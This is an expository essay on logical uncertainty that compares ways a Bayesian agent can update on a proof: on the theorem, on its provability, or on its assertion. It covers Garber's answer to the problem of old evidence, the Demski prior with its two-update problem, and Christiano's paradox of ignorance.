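# Updating on a Theorem or on Its Provability: Bayesian Learning under Logical Uncertainty

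## What can an agent that is uncertain about mathematics learn from a proof?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth or provability follows from axioms that a reasoner accepts. The reasoner is unsure only because it has not done the computation. For example, almost no one knows the 10^100th decimal digit of π. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that people give each possible value of that digit a probability of about one tenth, though nothing about it is random. Similarly, 1/ln N is a reasonable guess for the probability that a very large number N is prime before anyone has tried dividing it by anything.

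Ordinary probability theory does not allow for such guesses, and philosophers and statisticians have worried about this gap since at least 1950. Much of the recent work comes from agent foundations, a field that studies idealised reasoners and decision-makers. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) list logical uncertainty among the open problems for an agent smaller than the world it has to model. Such an agent cannot derive everything, so it learns some mathematics by reading proofs. A Bayesian agent learns by conditioning, which means discarding the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. To do that with a proof, it has to know what evidence the proof supplies, and there is more than one candidate.

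An agent that is unsure of a conjecture can learn about it from a proof of a related statement, as in an example the philosopher David Corfield gave in a comment on Yuan's article. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a frustum (a cone with its top cut off) and is 50% certain of it. A friend points out that, with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. A correct formula must pass this check, so the probability that the formula is correct and passes is 0.5. Corfield puts the probability that it is wrong but passes by luck at 0.1. Confidence in the formula therefore rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

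A proof can also lower an agent's confidence in a conjecture. If it establishes that x implies y, and the agent finds y hard to believe, the agent may come to doubt x. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* gives the Banach–Tarski paradox as a real example. According to this theorem, the axiom of choice implies that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may well reduce someone's belief in the axiom.

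Calculations of this sort are easiest with odds. The odds of x are P(x)/P(¬x), and Bayes' rule for evidence e then reads

P(x | e) / P(¬x | e) = [P(x) / P(¬x)] × [P(e | x) / P(e | ¬x)].

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if x holds divided by its probability if x does not hold. In Corfield's example the prior odds are 1:1. A correct formula passes with probability 1 and a wrong one with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the ratio is 5 and the new odds are 5:1. This form is convenient because the likelihood ratios of successive pieces of evidence multiply. Three theorems that each halve the odds of x reduce them from 1:1 to 1:8, a probability of one ninth.

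### Sentences, theorems and coherence

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, together with the usual rules of proof. A sentence of PA is a formula with no free variables, so it makes a definite claim, such as "there are infinitely many primes". A theorem is a sentence that PA proves, and an anti-theorem is a sentence whose negation PA proves. If PA is consistent, some sentences are neither, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Logicians call these sentences undecidable, and one of them is the sentence expressing that PA is consistent.

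A probability assignment is any function that gives each sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is computable if a program can calculate each of those numbers to any accuracy one asks for. So far nothing prevents an assignment from giving a sentence and its negation 0.9 each. The usual remedy is coherence, which is always coherence with some particular logic or theory L. An assignment P is coherent with L if

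- every theorem of L has probability 1,
- every sentence that L refutes has probability 0, and
- whenever L proves that φ and ψ are not both true, P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes coherence as the generalisation of consistency to probabilities. A completion of PA settles every undecidable sentence without contradicting PA or itself. The paper cites a 1964 result by Haim Gaifman that every probability assignment coherent with PA can be produced by spreading a total weight of 1 over these completions. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions in which it holds. Theorems hold in every completion and so get probability 1, while undecidable sentences can take intermediate values.

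### Logical omniscience

That last consequence is the problem. When a computation halts, PA proves its output, because a written record of the run can serve as the proof. An assignment coherent with PA therefore gives probability 1 to the correct output of every halting computation, including those that compute the digits of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a single digit. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then "1+1=2" provably implies φ. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that provably implies it, so the agent must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1+1=2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It suits a reasoner who has already had infinite time to think, which is how *Inductive Coherence* interprets coherent assignments.

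A logically omniscient agent also learns nothing from a proof. If t is a theorem and P(t) = 1, then P(x | t) = P(x ∧ t)/P(t) = P(x) for every x. In *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), the statistician Cosma Shalizi uses this fact to object to the whole enterprise. He argues that a conjecture PA decides already has probability 0 or 1. A conjecture PA leaves open may have a probability in between, but learning a theorem cannot change that probability. He concludes that a Bayesian agent is a very bad model of a human mathematician.

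The argument is valid for the setting Shalizi chooses, where the points of the probability space are models of one fixed set of axioms and every theorem holds at every point. A Bayesian can reply by choosing a larger space. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops a proposal of this kind from Ian Hacking. The space contains every world that is "personally possible" for the agent, meaning every world it has not yet ruled out by reasoning or observation. One of them might be a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. Seeing Euclid's proof eliminates that world, just as seeing a goat eliminates the worlds without a goat. This breaks none of the standard laws of probability, since only the set of points has changed. The drawback is that the agent's opinions now depend on how much weight it gives to various impossible worlds,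 and the axioms of arithmetic don't help it choose those weights.

The usual compromise in agent foundations is to require coherence with propositional logic alone, which is called propositional coherence. The agent sees how a sentence is built with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and treats everything else as an opaque block. It knows that x ∨ ¬x is certain and that x together with x→y yields y. But it does not know that "every number x equals itself" and "every number y equals itself" are the same claim, because the quantifiers are inside the blocks. A truth table can check propositional consistency in finite time, so a program can respect these constraints exactly. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski constructs a computable assignment that does so.

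Even propositional coherence is a considerable idealisation. Pettigrew's example of blameless logical ignorance is a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to work out whether Peirce's law, ((p→q)→p)→p, is a tautology. The student is surely not irrational to be less than certain before filling in the four rows. A propositionally coherent agent is certain of this and every other tautology from the start, however large the table, but it lacks knowledge of arithmetic.

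### Why no program can be coherent with PA

No program, however slow, computes a fully coherent assignment, because the theorems and anti-theorems of PA are recursively inseparable. The later results on manipulation also rely on this fact. It means that no program that always halts answers "yes" on every theorem and "no" on every anti-theorem, even if it is allowed to give either answer on undecidable sentences. Without the requirement to halt, a program could search through all proofs until it found a proof or a refutation, and the search would never end on an undecidable sentence.

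Scott Aaronson gives a short argument about programs in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* that is easy to adapt here. Let S be any program that halts on every sentence and outputs "yes" or "no". We can use S to build a program Q, which takes the text of a program M as input and works as follows.

1. Q writes down the sentence "M, given its own text as input, answers yes".
2. Q runs S on that sentence.
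3. Q gives the opposite answer to the one S gave.

Q always halts, because S does. When Q runs on its own text, it writes down the sentence σ, "Q, given its own text as input, answers yes". If S answers "no" to σ, then Q answers "yes". PA can prove this by following the run step by step, so σ is a theorem and S is wrong. If S answers "yes", then Q answers "no", which PA can prove in the same way, so σ is an anti-theorem and S is again wrong. Every always-halting program therefore gives the wrong answer on at least one sentence that PA decides, and the argument shows how to construct that sentence.

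Stronger axioms do not remove inseparability. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) traces the result for a very weak theory of arithmetic to Raymond Smullyan's work in 1958. The results in *On Rosser theories* (2024) give a sharper version for two much stronger theories, PA and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory).

No computable probability assignment can give every theorem probability 1 and every anti-theorem probability 0. Suppose P were such an assignment. A program could then calculate P(s) to within 1/4 and output "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. This program always halts. The calculated value is at least 3/4 for a theorem and at most 1/4 for an anti-theorem, so the program separates the two sets, which no program can do. The proof does not use the additivity condition.

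The same argument gives a stronger result when P is propositionally coherent. Suppose the program calculates P(s) to within 0.005 instead, and again answers "yes" when the result is above 1/2. It must misjudge some sentence. Either it rejects a theorem, which then has probability at most 0.505, or it accepts an anti-theorem, whose negation is a theorem with probability below 0.505. So some theorem t₁ has probability below 0.51. If P(t₁) is not already zero, the conditional assignment P(· | t₁) is also computable and propositionally coherent, so there is a theorem t₂ with P(t₂ | t₁) below 0.51. The conjunction t₁ ∧ t₂ is also a theorem, and its probability is below 0.51², about 0.26. Ten rounds produce a theorem to which the agent gives a probability of roughly one in a thousand, and further rounds make the probability as small as we like.

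So a computable, propositionally coherent agent always has arbitrarily large surprises ahead of it. Demski recalls in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone told him about an "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell" theorem based on a fact of this kind. The "hell" is the logarithmic penalty for forecasts, which grows without bound as the probability assigned to a truth approaches zero.

A program can still approach coherence over time. *Inductive Coherence* describes algorithms that output a series of computable probability assignments whose limit is coherent with PA, though the limit is not computable. Convergence alone is a weak guarantee, since such an algorithm may assign a sentence any probability until it finds a proof. But to converge, the agent has to change its beliefs as it finds proofs, and the Bayesian proposal is that it should make each change by conditioning.

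### Three events that a proof might reveal

Suppose the agent, after seeing n−1 other theorems, now sees a proof of t. It could condition on any of three events.

The most direct thing an agent can learn from a proof of a theorem t is t itself. The agent updates on the theorem by replacing its probability distribution P with P(· | t), which eliminates every situation where t is false.

A proof establishes more than truth, however, because PA does not prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Write □t for "t is provable in PA", which is itself a sentence of arithmetic because proofs can be coded as numbers. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski has the agent update on provability by replacing P with P(· | □t). The agent learns something about t from this update only if it also believes that what PA proves is true. Demski ensures this by using GLS, a logic of provability that includes the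 principle □t→t.

The remaining candidate is the event that t was the n-th sentence shown to the agent, and conditioning on this event is called updating on the assertion. It requires a prior over whole sequences of assertions, so that the agent already assigns probabilities to which sentence will come next. The idea is Sam Eisenstat's, and Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

A small example shows that the choice matters. Let t be the implication x→y. The agent gives x probability 0.5 and suspects x may be undecidable. It assumes that its source shows only theorems of PA and that these theorems are true. The weights are invented and add up to 20.

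| Situation | x | x→y | PA proves x→y | x→y is the n-th sentence shown | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | yes | yes | 1 |
| B | true | true | yes | no | 3 |
| C | true | true | no | no | 1 |
| D | true | false | no | no | 5 |
| E | false | true | yes | yes | 1 |
| F | false | true | yes | no | 1 |
| G | false | true | no | no | 8 |

There is no row in which x and x→y are both false, because an implication with a false premise is automatically true.

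If the agent conditions on x→y, it discards only situation D. The remaining situations have a total weight of 15, and those where x is true have a weight of 5, so the probability of x drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Equivalently, the odds of x halve, because x→y had probability 1/2 given x and probability 1 given ¬x.

If the agent conditions on □(x→y), it discards C, D and G, leaving 6 situations. Since x holds in 4 of them, its probability rises to 2/3. The result differs from conditioning on x→y because of G, where x is false and the implication is therefore true. But in G, PA does not refute x and has no other way to prove x→y, so the implication has no proof.

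If the agent conditions on having seen x→y at step n, only A and E remain, with equal weight. The probability of x stays at 1/2 because, in this table, the source was equally likely to produce x→y at step n whether x was true or false.

All three calculations apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same prior. Regardless of the invented weights, conditioning on x→y itself can never raise the probability of x, because ¬x already makes the implication certain. Conditioning on the provability of x→y can raise or lower the probability of x, and the effect of conditioning on the assertion depends on how the agent expects its source to behave.

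Bayesians usually say that an agent should condition on everything it has learned, which seems to favor the assertion over the other two, since in this example it is the most complete description of what happened. But conditioning on the assertion, unlike conditioning on the bare theorem, requires a model of the source that gives probabilities for what the agent will be shown and when, and that model may be badly wrong.

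### Coherence and manipulation as tests

Two standards are available for comparing these updates, and both concern what happens over a long run of proofs.

The coherence standard requires the agent's probabilities to be propositionally coherent at every stage, which conditioning preserves as long as the evidence did not have probability zero. It also requires that, as the agent sees every theorem of PA in some order, the probability of each sentence converge to a limit, and that these limits together form an assignment coherent with PA. This is not hard to achieve for sentences that PA decides, since the proof or refutation eventually turns up. It is harder for undecidable sentences, because an endless stream of theorems may bear on one of them without ever settling it.

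The manipulation standard concerns how far a truthful source can move an agent's belief in a sentence that the proofs so far have not settled, and whether it can then move that belief back. The source shows the agent only theorems of PA, each with a valid proof, but chooses which theorems to show and in what order. Demski calls an agent trollable if such a source can repeatedly push the belief as near to 0 or to 1 as it likes. If the source does this forever, the belief never converges, so a trollable agent also fails the coherence standard. The source need not be hostile, or even separate from the agent. An agent that searches for proofs on its own also finds them in some order, and Demski's main worry is that it might mislead itself.

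## How have philosophers modelled learning that one claim entails another?

Much of the philosophical work on this question grew out of a puzzle about physics. The perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed, in 1915, that his new theory of gravity accounted for the excess. Physicists have treated this as strong support for general relativity ever since. In his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*, the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that a Bayesian cannot explain why. If everyone already knows the evidence E, then P(E) = 1, and so P(E | T) = 1 for any theory T with non-zero probability. Bayes' theorem then gives

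P(T | E) = P(T) × P(E | T) / P(E) = P(T).

The evidence leaves the theory as probable as it was before, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Glymour gave other examples, such as Newton's use of Kepler's laws, which predated the *Principia*.

The most influential reply came from Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He separates two questions that Glymour's argument treats as one. The first is why Mercury's motion still counts as good evidence for relativity today, when everyone already knows about both. Garber thinks a counterfactual can answer this, because someone who had not known about the motion would have become more confident in the theory on discovering it. The second is how a fact that Einstein already knew could increase his confidence in 1915. A counterfactual can't explain that increase, because it actually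 happened.

Garber argues that Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory entailed the already known motion of Mercury's perihelion. If a physicist builds a theory to fit evidence E and knows from the start that it does, there is nothing left to discover, so E should not raise the theory's probability any further. A logically omniscient agent is always in that position, because it sees everything a theory entails as soon as it considers the theory. Bayesians therefore need an account of logical learning to explain ordinary science as well as mathematics.

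### Good's and Hacking's proposals

One of two earlier proposals came from the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in papers from 1968 to 1977 that probabilities may "evolve" through reasoning alone. In Garber's reconstruction, an agent that learns that T entails E sets P(E | T) to 1 and then adjusts its other probabilities until they are coherent again.

But the agent can do this in many ways. Suppose P(T) = 0.4 and P(T ∧ E) = 0.3. These two numbers must become equal, but the agent could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. Good's rule gives no reason to prefer any of these. The rule also fails in the case of Mercury, where P(E) = 1, because P(E | T) is already 1 and the agent has nothing to adjust.

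The other proposal, from Ian Hacking in 1967, is to use a larger space of worlds. He applied it to the standard betting argument for coherence, on which an incoherent agent will accept a set of bets that together lose money in every possible world. If only logically possible worlds count, a bet against a theorem is a sure loss. In Hacking's larger space, the bet wins in some worlds that the agent has not yet ruled out.

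### Garber's model

Garber's approach resembles Hacking's, but he specifies the worlds by shrinking the language. He imagines something like a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, rather than one probability function for the whole of science. For Mercury these sentences are T, E and T ⊢ E, which we read as "T entails E". The calculator treats all three as atoms with no internal structure. A possible world is any assignment of true or false to the three atoms, so there are eight. T ⊢ E is false in four of them, even if T does entail E. An agent can therefore give T ⊢ E any probability from 0 to 1 without being open to a sure loss.

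So far T ⊢ E could mean anything. Garber ties it to entailment with one condition, which he labels (K*):

P(A ∧ B ∧ (A ⊢ B)) = P(A ∧ (A ⊢ B)).

This gives probability zero to any situation where A is true, A entails B, and B is false. An agent that is certain of A and of A ⊢ B must therefore be certain of B. (In the logic of provability, the principle □x→x plays a similar role.)

Garber proves that (K*) does not bring back logical omniscience. Some probability functions satisfy it while giving every sentence A ⊢ B a value strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. He also proves that learning T ⊢ E can raise the probability of T when E is old evidence, with P(E) = 1. Apart from a few degenerate choices of T and E, this happens on infinitely many functions satisfying (K*), whatever intermediate values we choose for P(T) and P(T ⊢ E).

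The table below contains Garber's numerical example, where the agent is certain of E. The last column is an invented variant where the agent gives E a probability of 0.9.

| T | E | T ⊢ E | Probability (E certain) | Probability (E doubted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| true | true | false | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| true | false | true | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | false | 0 | 0.04 |
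| false | true | true | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| false | true | false | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| false | false | true | 0 | 0.01 |
| false | false | false | 0 | 0.05 |

In both columns, the probability of T starts at 0.4. If the agent conditions on T ⊢ E, the remaining rows have a total probability of 0.40, and those where T is true account for 0.30 of it, so the probability of T rises to 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 in both.

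If the agent instead conditions on the material conditional T→E, it discards only the rows where T is true and E is false. When E is certain, those rows already have probability zero, so T stays at 0.4 and Glymour's problem remains. When E is in doubt, those rows have probability 0.04, and discarding them lowers T to 0.36/0.96 = 0.375. In this case, the two updates move the agent's belief in T in opposite directions.

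The material conditional T→E is a much weaker claim than that T entails E. It is true whenever E is true, whatever T may be, so an agent certain of Mercury's motion is also certain that "if this theory of biology is correct, Mercury moves as it does". Pettigrew makes the same point by calling entailment a modal claim, which concerns what must be the case if T is true. The material conditional does not concern this. Garber therefore warns against a rule that would force an agent certain of A→B to be certain of A ⊢ B. Under that rule, anyone who knew E would have to believe that every hypothesis entails it.

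### When does an entailment support a theory?

The increase to 0.75 depends on the numbers Garber chose. In his example, T ⊢ E has probability 0.75 if T is true and 1/6 if T is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the odds of T from 2:3 to 3:1. Other numbers also satisfy (K*). If P(E) stays at 1 and P(T) and P(T ⊢ E) both stay at 0.4, but the probability in the first row, that T is true and entails E, falls from 0.30 to 0.06, then learning the entailment lowers the probability of T from 0.4 to 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. Garber concedes that he could not find an illuminating description of the cases in which the ratio ought to exceed 1. He shows that a Bayesian agent can respond to the discovery as Einstein did, but leaves open whether a reasonable agent would.

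The ratio can differ from 1 even though whether T entails E is a matter of logic. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, published alongside Garber's essay, Jeffrey gives as a reason that a true theory entails only truths. His example is Newton's explanation of the tides. Jeffrey conjectures that before Newton knew the facts about the tides, he expected his theory to imply something definite about them. Whatever it implied would have to be correct if the theory was true, but might well be wrong if the theory was false.

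David Lewis turned this into a theorem, and the effect can be strong. Suppose an agent gives T a probability of 0.4, is sure that T yields some definite prediction about the tides, and thinks the prediction would have a 0.1 probability of being correct if T were false. A correct prediction then raises the probability of T to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 87%.

This does not cover the case where it comes as a surprise that the theory has any bearing on the tides. John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore therefore weakened the assumptions. Let S be "T entails some claim about the tides" and R be "T entails the true claim about the tides". They assume that

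- learning S would not make the agent more doubtful of T, and
- the agent is not already sure that T entails nothing false about the tides.

By (K*), T ∧ S and T ∧ R are equally probable, since a true theory that entails something about the tides entails the truth about them. Provided P(T) is not zero,

P(T ∧ R) = P(T ∧ S) ≥ P(T)P(S) > P(T)P(R),

and dividing by P(R) gives P(T | R) > P(T). The strict inequality comes from the second assumption, which makes S more probable than R.

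The first assumption also matters. Jeffrey imagines a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the stretching of light as it climbs out of a gravitational field. This should count against the theory, because it suggests that the theory is inconsistent and implies everything. Even learning that the theory implies *something* about the red shift should count against it.

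Later authors looked for assumptions that apply more widely. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, credits John Earman with a 1992 refinement that gives the increase Garber wanted. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, replaced entailment with explanation, so that a theory can gain support by making the evidence probable without entailing it. Hartmann and Fitelson also drop the assumption that P(E) = 1. They let X be "T is a satisfactory explanation of E" and Y be "T's nearest competitor is a satisfactory explanation of E". Given four constraints on how X and Y bear on T, they prove that P(T | X) > P(T).

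A result of this form follows easily from the constraints. P(T | X) is an average of the probability of T in the two cases where X holds, with and without Y. If T is more probable in each of those than in either of the cases where X fails, learning X must raise the probability of T. The dispute is therefore about whether the constraints are justified. Kinney (2019) argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that the solutions of Hartmann and Fitelson and of Sprenger are either unsound or under-motivated. Howson objects that an agent's background knowledge would normally include the standards for a satisfactory explanation. That knowledge already settles whether X is true, so a coherent agent could not be unsure of X, which reintroduces logical omniscience.

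Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, give rival theories a larger role. They propose that a theory gains support when we become more confident that it is the only way to account for what we already know.

### Is this really learning an entailment?

(K*) is too weak to determine what "entails" means. Garber points out that it still holds if we read A ⊢ B as "A and B". It also holds if we read A ⊢ B as A→B, which he needs to avoid, because A and A→B together yield B. (K*) doesn't make entailment transitive either, so an agent may be more confident that A entails B and B entails C than that A entails C. Garber is willing to add conditions of this kind, but each one limits what the agent can be uncertain about, and enough of them would make it logically omniscient.

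Howson also repeats Ellery Eells's objection that Garber's agent must be certain of U→V whenever that is a tautology, yet may doubt T ⊢ E even if T and E have the same forms as U and V. Howson calls this "selective blindness". Garber's defence is that an agent can be certain that a sentence is true without being certain that it is *valid*, meaning true whatever the facts. He also offers an optional rule that gives A ⊢ B probability 1 whenever A→B is a tautology. He loses little by adding it, because entailments in science usually depend on quantifiers and mathematics, which are hidden inside the atomic sentences. The result resembles propositional coherence, the compromise common in agent foundations.

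Like any claim about provability, "T entails E" is an arithmetical statement, and Howson also finds it bizarre that a fact of arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. This is much less strange when T is a conjecture in arithmetic, because facts of arithmetic are the sort of evidence one would expect for it. If entailment means provability from the axioms of PA, T ⊢ E becomes □(T→E), and Garber's agent is updating on provability.

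Howson's main objection is that Garber treats the wrong fact as evidence. Physicists say that Mercury's motion supports relativity, but in Garber's model the support comes from the entailment. Howson accepts that discovering the entailment was almost certainly the immediate cause of the rise in confidence. But a cause of belief need not be evidence for it, since a drug might have had the same effect. He prefers an older form of Bayesianism that does not set P(E) to 1. It compares the probability of the motion given relativity with its probability given the rival theory, and the ratio strongly favours relativity.

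This is a plausible account of why the motion is good evidence. But the calculation needs P(E | T), and someone who has not discovered that T entails E does not know that this probability is 1. Howson's account therefore explains what to believe once the entailment is known, but doesn't answer Garber's question of how to change one's beliefs on discovering it.

### Learning that no sentence expresses

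Garber's agent can learn an entailment only if it already has a sentence for it, with a probability attached. Pettigrew argues that an agent can sometimes learn a logical fact without having such a sentence. For example, someone may have opinions about T, E and T ⊢ E without having grasped how the third is related to the other two. When she grasps this, she rules out exactly one of the eight worlds, the one where T and T ⊢ E are true and E is false. None of her three sentences is false in only that world, so she has nothing to condition on.

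For these cases Pettigrew recommends "superconditioning". The agent's probabilities must come from some set of weights on worlds, and learning removes worlds and rescales the remaining weights. In his example an agent assigns probability 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to A ∨ B, and has no opinion about A ∧ B. Weights of 2/12 for both being true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither produce these probabilities. If the agent then works out that A and B are not both true, it removes the first weight and divides the others by 10/12. A falls to 1/10, B to 3/5 and A ∨ B to 7/10. Pettigrew shows that an agent who plans to update in any other way will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. But sometimes more than one set of weights produces the agent's probabilities, and then superconditioning may allow several different updates.

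One objection to Hacking's approach is that it excuses laziness, since an agent that never reasons never rules anything out. Pettigrew follows Hacking in answering this with Good's 1967 theorem that an agent facing a decision never expects to do worse by first obtaining free information and conditioning on it. Reasoning takes effort, but the agent should still do it whenever the expected improvement in its decisions is worth more than that effort. By this standard, a logic lecturer who doubts a simple law is irrational, while a beginner with the same doubt may not be. A being that could reason instantly and without effort would have to be logically omniscient to meet the standard.

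## Why is taking in a proof different from conditioning on a sentence?

In Garber's and Pettigrew's models, learning a logical fact removes some worlds without changing the relative weights of the others. Most programs that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences update differently when they find a proof. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant noticed this difference while looking for a good prior over the sentences that a set of axioms leaves undecided, and named it the two-update problem.

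The difference takes two forms. First, building a prior on axioms that include x gives different beliefs from building it without x and then conditioning on x. Second, when a program that approximates a prior finds a proof, it improves its approximation in a way that does not look like conditioning. Demski and Garrabrant found both effects in every prior they came up with, beginning with Demski's own.

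### The Demski prior

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), builds a random theory one sentence at a time:

1. Start with a set of axioms, which may be empty.
2. Draw a sentence at random from a fixed distribution that favours short sentences.
3. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with the axioms and with every sentence kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

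The probability of a sentence is the chance that the theory eventually contains it. These probabilities are coherent with the starting axioms. The process eventually draws every theorem and keeps it, because a theorem can't contradict a consistent theory that includes the axioms. The theory can't contain both a sentence and its negation, but it must eventually contain one of them, because a theory that rules out both is already inconsistent. Any sentence consistent with the axioms could be drawn first, so every such sentence has positive probability.

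As a toy example, suppose the process starts with no axioms and draws only from a, ¬a, b and ¬b, with equal chances. Then a and b behave like independent coin flips. Let x be the sentence a∨b. We can then compare taking in a proof of x with conditioning on x.

To condition on x, we let the process run freely and throw away every run that ends with a and b both false. The three remaining outcomes are equally likely, so a has probability 2/3.

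To add x as an axiom, we put it in the theory before the first draw. If the first draw is a, then b is equally likely to be true or false. If the first draw is ¬a, the process discards ¬b whenever it draws it, so b must be true. The same holds with a and b swapped. Adding up the cases gives the fifth column of the table, where a has probability 5/8. In the last column, the process draws a or ¬a four times as often as b or ¬b, as it might if a were the shorter sentence.

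| a | b | Start | Conditioned on a∨b | a∨b as an axiom | a∨b as an axiom, a drawn more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| true | false | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| false | true | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| false | false | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of a** | | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.55 |
| **Probability of b** | | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.70 |

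The difference comes from the runs that begin with ¬a. Half of them go on to draw ¬b, and conditioning discards those runs entirely. With the axiom, the process discards only the draw of ¬b and continues until it draws b, so the runs that begin with ¬a keep all their probability. The axiom also makes the result depend on which sentence tends to come up first, whereas conditioning treats a and b alike in this example.

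Taking in a proof of x and conditioning on x both produce probability assignments that are coherent with x. The assignments differ only on sentences that x neither implies nor rules out.

In the full Demski prior, the process can also draw x, which narrows the gap between conditioning on x and adding it as an axiom. If we add a∨b and its negation to the pool, with the same chance as the other sentences, conditioning on a∨b gives a probability of 21/32, or about 0.656, while adding it as an axiom still gives 0.625. The less likely x is to come out true by chance, the larger the share of surviving runs in which the process drew x (or something that implies it) early on, and the more conditioning resembles adding an axiom.

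*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a 2013 workshop note by Hahn, reports an example, raised by Paul Christiano, in which the Demski process gives odd probabilities. Take 10^100 unrelated statements φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and suppose that exactly 90% of them are true. It seems that each should have probability 0.9. But the process flips a fair coin for each statement until it has made 10% of them false, which happens after about 2·10^99 statements, and it then has to make all the rest true. Short statements tend to come up first, so they end up with probabilities near 0.5.

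Suppose exactly nine of ten statements are true. If the process has this statistic as an axiom and goes through the statements in a fixed order, the first is false with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on down to 1/512 for each of the last two. If we instead flip ten coins and keep only the runs with exactly nine truths, each statement is true with probability 0.9.

We could use the coins for any fixed finite list of sentences by picking truth values at random and throwing away the choices that violate the axioms. But the answers would depend heavily on which sentences are on the list, and they wouldn't converge as the list grows.

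### What happens when the program finds a proof

No program can carry out step 3 exactly, since it would have to recognise every consistent set of sentences, so Demski gives an approximation. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, the program draws sentences until it gets A or ¬A. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and discards the draw if it finds one. Then it records which of the two it reached, increases t, and starts again with an empty theory. Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so runs with undetected contradictions become rare as t grows. The share of runs that end in A converges to the exact probability.

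Suppose a∨b is a theorem of the starting axioms but has a long proof. While t is small, the program does not detect that ¬a and ¬b conflict, and it treats a and b as independent coin flips. Once t is large enough for the program to find the proof, it starts retracting the draws that cause the conflict. In the toy version, its estimate for a moves from 0.5 to 0.625, whereas an agent that started with the same beliefs and conditioned on a∨b would move to 0.667. The program therefore handles the proof as if it had acquired an axiom, which is the second form of the problem.

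There is a quick way to get rid of the first form. Write P_T for the prior built on a finite set of axioms T, and P_∅ for the prior built on none. We can simply redefine P_T as P_∅(· | T), the axiom-free prior conditioned on all of T. Adding x to the axioms and conditioning on x then agree by definition. (PA has infinitely many axioms, which might have probability zero taken together, so it needs more care.)

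The redefinition doesn't explain how a program should respond to a proof, though. It moves that problem into the calculation of P_∅. If T proves a∨b, then "if the axioms of T hold, so does a∨b" is a theorem of pure logic. P_∅ already gives that sentence probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing. But the program can only approximate P_∅, and finding the proof changes this approximation, because the program starts to discard draws that it used to keep.

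Christiano's paradox of ignorance suggests that there is a reason for calculating a number more accurately to follow the same rule as receiving evidence, even though the two are not the same. Without such a reason, the difference between taking in a proof and conditioning on a sentence might need no explanation.

### The paradox of ignorance

The paradox appears in section 6.1.5 of a technical report that Christiano wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a centre of agent foundations research. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report* (2014), the main difficulty was to relax logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner without losing the ability to make useful inferences or update correctly on evidence.

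Two agents want to know whether φ(n) holds for every number n, where φ is a property that a program can check. They use the same prior and the axioms of PA, but one has far more computing power to approximate the prior. Both can also use a machine that computes φ(n) for any n they choose, taking longer for larger n. The generalisation is true, but PA does not prove it, so neither agent will ever find a proof.

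The weak agent has proved almost nothing. It asks the machine about φ(1), φ(2) and φ(3), gets three quick confirmations, and becomes more confident of the generalisation each time. The strong agent has already proved all the small cases, so they have probability 1 and it learns nothing when the machine confirms them. It has to wait for cases too large for it to have proved, and the machine is slow on those, so the strong agent learns more slowly than the weak one despite having more computing power.

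Christiano considers several possible solutions. In one, the strong agent has lost nothing because it learned earlier. Each time it proved a case, its approximation raised the probability of the generalisation as much as seeing the machine's answer would have.

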